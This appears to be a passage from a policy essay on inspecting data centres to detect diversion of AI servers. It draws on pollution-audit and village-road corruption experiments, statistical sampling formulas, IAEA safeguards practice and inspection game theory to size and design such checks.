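- From the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

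The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

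The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. Those plants also began to pollute less, especially the dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Because every plant in the new system got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. There are hints that the accuracy bonus and the repeat readings each helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and firms that had recently had a repeat reading became more accurate even at plants under the old system. But the researchers did not randomise either of these. They also argue, plausibly, that the parts depend on each other. An auditor chosen by the plant has a reason to please it even if someone else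 pays the fee, and a randomly assigned auditor who earns too little to do the measurements will still be tempted to invent them.

More visits alone might have achieved little. In a parallel experiment published in 2018, the same researchers doubled the rate of the regulator's own inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, apparently because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits the inspectors chose themselves.

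### From smokestacks to servers

An auditor hired by the data centre it inspects would have almost exactly the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied, and a seller's employees inspecting a buyer would have a similar one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that neither the buyer nor the seller should choose or pay the inspector. The exporter could instead pay into a shared fund for each licence, and BIS could pick the inspector at random.

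Smuggling servers involves far more money, though. An auditor in Gujarat could earn $350 more by being among the most accurate rather than the least. The alleged proceeds from a single server in Keelung were about 800 times as much, so a bribe of a hundred times the bonus would take only about an eighth of them. Random assignment still helps because the smuggler does not know in advance whom to bribe. But once the inspector arrives, the pay scheme is unlikely to outweigh a large bribe.

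Repeat visits should carry over best to hardware inspections because they don't rely on the first inspector's honesty. A smuggler would have to bribe the second inspector as well, or stage the site again at short notice. Ten days is too long to wait, however, because servers, unlike a plant's chimney, may be gone by then, and nobody could tell whether the first inspector lied or the operator moved them afterwards. A second visit the next day would largely settle that. The second inspector must also use a different method, such as starting the machines if the first inspector only read labels.

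The Gujarat reforms did not deal with staging. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both the old and new systems, and Duflo and colleagues note that a plant could have run its pollution controls just for the day. The reforms did not eliminate false reports either. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

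### Government auditors and local people

Local people see more than a visiting official, and they may care more about the result. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested whether this makes them better monitors, using 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money, typically around $8,800.

Before construction began, Olken told officials in randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely come, when the normal chance was about 4%. The auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting, so a dishonest official risked public shame and, in rare cases, prosecution. In other randomly chosen villages, hundreds of residents received invitations to the meetings at which officials had to account for the money, and in some of these villages they also received anonymous comment forms. Some villages got both the audits and the invitations.

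Engineers estimated how much money had gone missing by digging samples out of the finished roads and asking local suppliers about prices and workers about their wages. They also built a few test roads to measure how much sand and gravel is lost in honest construction. On average, officials could not account for about 24% of the spending.

Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. The invitations raised meeting attendance by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms reduced the overall loss by a statistically significant amount.

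Residents did reduce the theft of wages. They had a personal reason to notice if their pay was stolen, while few people would confront the village head over missing gravel. The comment forms also helped, but only when schools distributed them without involving the village government.

Like the villagers with the gravel, most data-centre workers lose nothing personally when a server goes to China. Olken's results therefore support paying informants a reward and giving them a way to report that bypasses their managers. The results are less useful for predicting how much a worker would notice, because a technician who handles servers every day knows far more about them than most villagers know about the thickness of a road.

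Almost 20% of the spending was still missing even in villages where everybody knew the auditors were coming. Most of the auditors' findings concerned faulty procedures and did not prove theft. An inspector of AI servers who mainly checks whether the file contains a lease and a signed delivery note is likely to find similar faults without proving that any servers were diverted. Public shame is also a weak deterrent for a front company whose owners plan to abandon it.

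Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that they replaced one form of corruption with another, much as importers switch routes.

Newer evidence broadly supports Olken's findings on audits. Brazil has used a lottery to choose which municipalities the federal government audits, and a 2018 study found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. *Monitoring Corruption*, a 2020 working paper by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, is more favourable to local participation than Olken was. It reanalyses the Indonesian experiment and finds that involving residents substantially reduced the missing money in villages without an audit, but had no effect where auditors were coming anyway.

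This is a second look at the same villages, not a new experiment, so it needs confirmation elsewhere. But people plausibly make less effort to watch their officials when they expect a professional to do it. The same could happen at a data centre with a well-publicised inspection programme. A technician who sees servers leave at night would take a serious risk by reporting it, and might reasonably leave it to the inspectors.

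## How many checks are needed

If technicians leave the monitoring to inspectors, who rarely have time to check every machine, the inspectors need to check a large enough sample. The sample size depends mostly on the smallest diversion they want to catch and how often a check reveals a missing or fake machine. It also depends on how likely detection must be to deter smuggling.

### Drawing a sample

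Suppose an operator has declared *N* servers, of which *D* are missing or are replicas. An inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the declaration and looks for those machines. Write *C(N, n)* for the number of different groups of *n* servers that the inspector could pick. In *C(N − D, n)* of these groups every server is genuine, so the inspector finds nothing wrong. All the groups are equally likely, and the detection probability is therefore

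*P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)*.

If the sample is small compared with the site, each pick has about the same chance, *D/N*, of landing on a bad machine. The formula then simplifies to

*P ≈ 1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ*.

If 5% of a site's 2,107 declared servers (105) are missing, inspectors need about 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The exact formula gives 58. A site ten times as large with the same share missing would also need about 59. At an hour per machine, the checks would cost the operator about $1,400 in lost rent.

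The inspectors in the Johor example looked for only 15 serial numbers from a list of 1,000. If 50 of the 1,000 servers had been missing, the inspectors would have had a 54% chance of discovering that at least one was gone.

These figures assume that a check never fails. Let *q* be the chance that one check recognises a bad machine when it lands on one. Then

*P ≈ 1 − (1 − qD/N)ⁿ*.

If *q* is 0.7, roughly what some of the experiments on rare targets would suggest, the inspector needs 85 checks instead of 59. Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between the two parts of detection, which *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* calls the selection probability and the identification probability.

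If someone has moved genuine labels onto good replicas and the inspector only reads labels, *q* is zero, so the detection probability is zero even if the inspector reads all 2,107 labels. An inspector who starts ten randomly chosen machines has a 40% chance of detecting the same fraud.

The formula also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently, which is reasonable if inspectors miss replicas through lapses of attention but wrong if they don't know how to recognise one. Suppose 70% of inspectors can always recognise a replica and 30% never can. The average *q* is still 0.7, but the detection probability can't exceed 70%, however many machines the inspector examines. Sending a different inspector would help more than having the same one examine a larger sample.

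### How small a diversion matters

The simple approximation breaks down when very few machines are missing. For a single missing server among 2,107, it asks for more than 6,000 checks. It is better in that case to look at the problem from the other side. Each missing server has a chance of about *n/N* of being in the sample, so

*P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴰ*.

The table uses the site with 2,107 servers and a target of 95%.

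| Missing servers | Why this number might matter | Checks if *q* = 1 | Checks if *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any larger cluster | About 1,640 | Impossible |
| 8 | Largest order without a site visit, in the Keelung prosecutors' account | About 660 | About 940 |
| 95 | Roughly BIS's threshold for remote access | About 65 | About 93 |
| 105 | 5% of the site | 58 | 84 |
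| 421 | 20% of the site | 14 | 20 |

If two servers are missing and checks are imperfect, an inspector cannot achieve a 95% chance of detecting at least one gap, because even an inspector who examined every machine would miss both gaps 9% of the time.

Even 940 checks would cost the operator only about $23,000 in rent, less than 1% of the price of eight servers. The main constraint is the inspectors' time. A site visit of a day or two can reliably detect the loss of a hundred servers, but detecting the loss of eight would take weeks unless the operator lets the inspectors test many machines at once.

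The IAEA first sets a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, its measure is the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to yield that quantity. The agency uses an approximate formula, which requires at most three more samples than the exact one.

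Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, analyze the real case of spent fuel stores beside European nuclear power stations. Each store holds 80 to 190 sealed casks, and each cask contains 19 fuel elements. A single element contains about one significant quantity of plutonium, so inspectors need to detect even one broken seal. If one of 100 casks has a broken seal, an inspector must check 50 seals for a 50% chance of finding it, and 84 for a five in six chance. At five minutes per seal, checking 84 takes seven hours.

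Inspectors who visit more often can check fewer seals each time. In the same example, they can achieve an expected detection time of six months by checking 84 seals in one visit a year, 50 in each of two visits, or 46 in each of three. The single visit requires the fewest checks in total and the least travel.

At the other extreme, inspectors in Shavit's snapshot scheme for checking AI training runs need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run and saved a snapshot of it. The formula is essentially the one above, with *D* as the number of chips in the run and *q* as the chance that a chip saved a snapshot. If a chip saves one every ten days on average, *q* over 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%.

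Shavit considers a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Finishing the run in 30 days would take about 1,300 chips. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

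The cask inspectors check most of the seals, while Shavit's inspectors would check about one chip in 500 each month. Shavit's sample can be smaller because there would be 1,300 bad chips but only one bad seal. A government concerned about large training runs can therefore check a much smaller share of the hardware than one that wants to trace every stolen server.

Using fewer chips for longer would barely help a cheater, because each chip would face more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that it would lower the probability of detection by less than 5%. Cheating with several companies' chips works better if inspectors audit only one of the companies. He therefore proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the world's whole stock of chips, which is why the number of checks is so high.

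The assumed stock of ten million chips was more than five times the world's total in 2022, but it is no longer a generous assumption. Judging by its recent revenue, Nvidia sells perhaps four or five million accelerators a year. As the stock grows, catching a run of the same size takes proportionally more checks.

### What false alarms cost

A more sensitive check usually produces more false alarms, and these can outnumber the real findings when diversion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites are diverting servers, and a check flags 80% of those sites and 5% of the others. It will flag 16 diverting sites, miss four, and wrongly flag 49 other sites, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be correct.

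Revisiting all 65 would take one export control officer about half a year at the average fiscal 2025 pace. Meanwhile, the 49 innocent operators would have reason to complain, particularly if BIS held up their deliveries.

Choosing sites well makes alarms much more reliable. If analysts can pick 1,000 sites of which 200 are diverting hardware, the same check flags 160 of those 200 and 40 innocent sites. Four in five alarms are then correct, even though the check itself is no more accurate.

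Some checks produce far fewer false alarms than others. A serial number on a running chip either matches the list or doesn't, apart from clerical errors. Power readings and signal delays vary for innocent reasons, so somebody has to choose a cut-off for raising an alarm. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that researchers in medicine and biology set the false-alarm rate by convention. Convention isn't good enough for nuclear inspections, where a false accusation can seriously harm both the accused state and the agency. BIS would have the same problem with a large Malaysian data centre. It should use power readings and signal delays to decide where to look, and base any accusation on serial numbers and documents.

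### What a second observer adds

Using two observers instead of one can reduce either missed violations or false alarms, depending on the rule for combining their reports. The table uses the same 1,000 sites and assumes that the observers' errors are independent.

| Rule for flagging a site | Guilty sites flagged, of 20 | Innocent sites flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One observer raises an alarm | 16 | 49 |
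| Either of two observers does | 19 | 96 |
| Both observers do | 13 | 2 or 3 |

An agency can use the two rules in turn. The "either" rule suits deciding where to send an inspector, since a missed site may never come up again. Requiring both checks is better before the agency takes a step that would ruin an innocent company.

Independence is doing most of the work here. Say each observer misses 30% of diversions. If their errors are independent, two observers both miss only 9% and three miss less than 3%. Now suppose that in 20% of cases the operator's guide takes everybody to the wrong hall, or everybody relies on the same forged lease. Let *c* be the chance of such a shared failure and *u* the chance that an observer misses the diversion for some other reason. With *k* observers, the chance that all of them miss it is

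*c + (1 − c)uᵏ*.

With *c* at 0.2 and *u* at 0.125, one observer misses 30%. Two together miss 21% and ten miss 20%, so going from two observers to ten helps very little.

Prosecutors describe something close to this in the Keelung and Supermicro cases, where the second group of visitors had the same interest in the sale as the first or saw some of the same replicas, so a third visitor on the same tour would have added little.

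The same caution applies to alarms. After one alarm from the check above, the odds of guilt are 16 to 49. A second independent alarm raises them to about 5 to 1. An alarm from an observer who has only read the first observer's report should not change them.

### Inspectors and opponents who plan ahead

A random sample protects an inspector against bad luck, but a smuggler also watches what the inspector does. Dresher (1962) studied this problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In the paper's model, the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, and the other side may tamper with the pool from which the inspector samples. Mathematicians call such problems inspection games.

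von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes and extends Dresher's model. An inspector has fewer visits than there are periods in which to make them. The inspected party can count the visits, and an inspector who is present during a violation always catches it. Once the visits have run out, the inspected party can cheat safely.

In a simple example, an inspector can make one visit in four quarters. The buyer may cheat once, and would lose as much if caught as it would gain if not. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability one-fifth. If the visit has not yet taken place, the probability rises to one-quarter in the second quarter, one-third in the third and certainty in the fourth. Overall, the visit has a 20% chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a 40% chance of falling in the last. The buyer's expected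 profit from cheating is still 60% of the full gain, because after the visit it can cheat in a later quarter without risk of being caught.

The inspector can do better with the same average effort by not fixing the number of visits. If each quarter has a 25% chance of a visit, whatever happened before, the buyer's expected profit falls to 50%, because the buyer never knows that it is safe. By contrast, in countries that BIS's Sentinel teams visit only every two or three years, a buyer who has just had a visit can expect a long break.

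Servers are in one way easier to monitor than the events in Dresher's game, because an inspector who arrives after a server has been removed can still see that it is missing, unless the operator has replaced it with a replica or a borrowed machine.

Later work gave more attention to errors and to the possibility that the inspected party decides not to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, treats an inspection as an extension of a statistical test. An ordinary test checks whether data fit a hypothesis, but in an inspection the inspected party may have chosen the violation so that the data still seem to fit.

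### When detection deters

The condition for deterrence is simple. Suppose a diverter gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *b* if caught. With detection probability *P*, the expected profit is *(1 − P)g − Pb*. Diversion doesn't pay if

*P > g/(g + b)*.

Avenhaus (2004) derives this result for arms control in *Applications of Inspection Games*. For an AI example, let *g* be $20 million, close to the illicit proceeds that prosecutors allege in Keelung. If the diverter would lose $60 million when caught, a 25% chance of detection is enough. The chance must be 67% if the loss is $10 million, and more than 95% if the diverter is a front company with $1 million to lose.

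This is a strong argument for holding someone with assets responsible. Fining a Taiwanese trading company that can't pay for its own servers adds almost nothing to *b*, but a deposit that the seller keeps after a failed inspection would add more. The threat of prison also adds to *b*, but only for people the police can reach.

The relevant *P* is the chance that a violator is both caught and punished. BIS failed to open an investigative lead after seven of the 38 unfavourable checks that its inspector general reviewed. If it failed at the same rate after every kind of finding, a violator with a 95% chance of being caught would have less than a 78% chance of being caught and punished.

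A bribe can make diversion profitable even when honest inspection would deter it. If the diverter pays an inspector *r* in advance, and the chance that somebody else exposes the diversion is *P′*, the expected profit is *g − P′(g + b) − r*. With a gain *g* of $20 million and a loss *b* of $10 million, an 80% chance of detection deters the diverter. If a bribe reduces that chance to 10%, the diverter can pay the inspector up to $17 million and still expect to break even.

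The largest bribe the diverter can sensibly pay falls to zero when *P′* reaches *g/(g + b)*, the original threshold. The checks that a bribed inspector cannot influence therefore have to be sufficient on their own, which in this example means catching two-thirds of diversions. This is demanding, but an agency that relies on one inspector's honesty hasn't really achieved the 80%.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest buyers then risk a loss too. If a false alarm happens with probability *α* and causes the buyer a loss of *f*, Avenhaus's condition becomes *P > (g + αf)/(g + b)*. The effect is small when false alarms are rare and the agency clears them up quickly.

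An inspector who is confident that everybody complies would rather not inspect, since visits could produce only false alarms. But if the inspector stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Avenhaus proposes that the inspector announce the inspection strategy in advance and stick to it. BIS could publish the minimum chance of a random visit for each class of buyer without revealing the dates.

Avenhaus also gives the example of Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors on public transport collected only about half of what they cost. If every passenger paid, the inspectors would collect no fines, yet the system would be a success. Comparing BIS's penalties with its enforcement budget has the same weakness. One reason for Munich's poor results was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. An officer who makes an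 appointment has a similar problem, because the people being checked know the officer is coming.

Nobody knows *g* and *b* precisely. Avenhaus and Krieger say that users of these models can often estimate gains and losses only very roughly, or not at all. They recall a dispute at the IAEA over whether to use the same detection probability for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett commented, "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem." For chip exports, it would be reasonable to check buyers more often when their chip model sells at a high premium in China and they have little to lose.

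### Where the models fail

Most of these calculations treat a server as either present or missing, but a diverter can also remove only some of its modules. Instead of taking 105 whole servers, a diverter could get the same 840 modules by removing one from each of 840 servers. Counting chassis would not reveal the loss. An inspector who opened the chassis would need only about six checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing module, because 40% of the servers would be missing one.

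Nuclear inspectors combine several methods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they look first for missing items, then for items missing part of their material, and finally for small differences that only a laboratory can measure. The more accurate methods cost more, so inspectors use them on fewer items. At a data centre, that would mean counting every chassis, reading the electronic ID numbers on perhaps a hundred servers, and opening and testing a few dozen.

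*Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines a simplification in the IAEA's models, the assumption that all items of one kind hold the same amount of material. When the amounts vary, a diverter would empty the fullest items first and so need fewer of them, which makes detection harder. At a site with both H100 and Blackwell servers, a smuggler would likewise take the more powerful Blackwells, so inspectors should sample the two groups separately.

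The sample also has to be random, so the guide must not be able to exclude a hall by saying that it is closed for maintenance. And the servers must stay in place while the inspectors work.

The most important assumption is that the list is complete, since an undeclared server or data centre cannot be selected for inspection. Shavit acknowledges that governments may be unable to locate many of the chips sold before tracking begins. If half of all diverted servers are at unlisted sites, inspectors who find 95% of the rest will find less than half of the total.

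Inspectors can roughly estimate how many sites a list is missing by comparing it with another list, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose manufacturers' sales records point to 400 sites in a region, electricity companies' records point to 300, and 240 sites are on both lists. The electricity records then include 60% of the 400 sites in the sales records. If they include the same share of all sites, there are 500 sites, and 40 of them are on neither list.

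That estimate is probably too low when people are hiding. A smuggler who buys through a reseller under a false name may also rent space in someone else's building, and so stay off both lists for the same reason.
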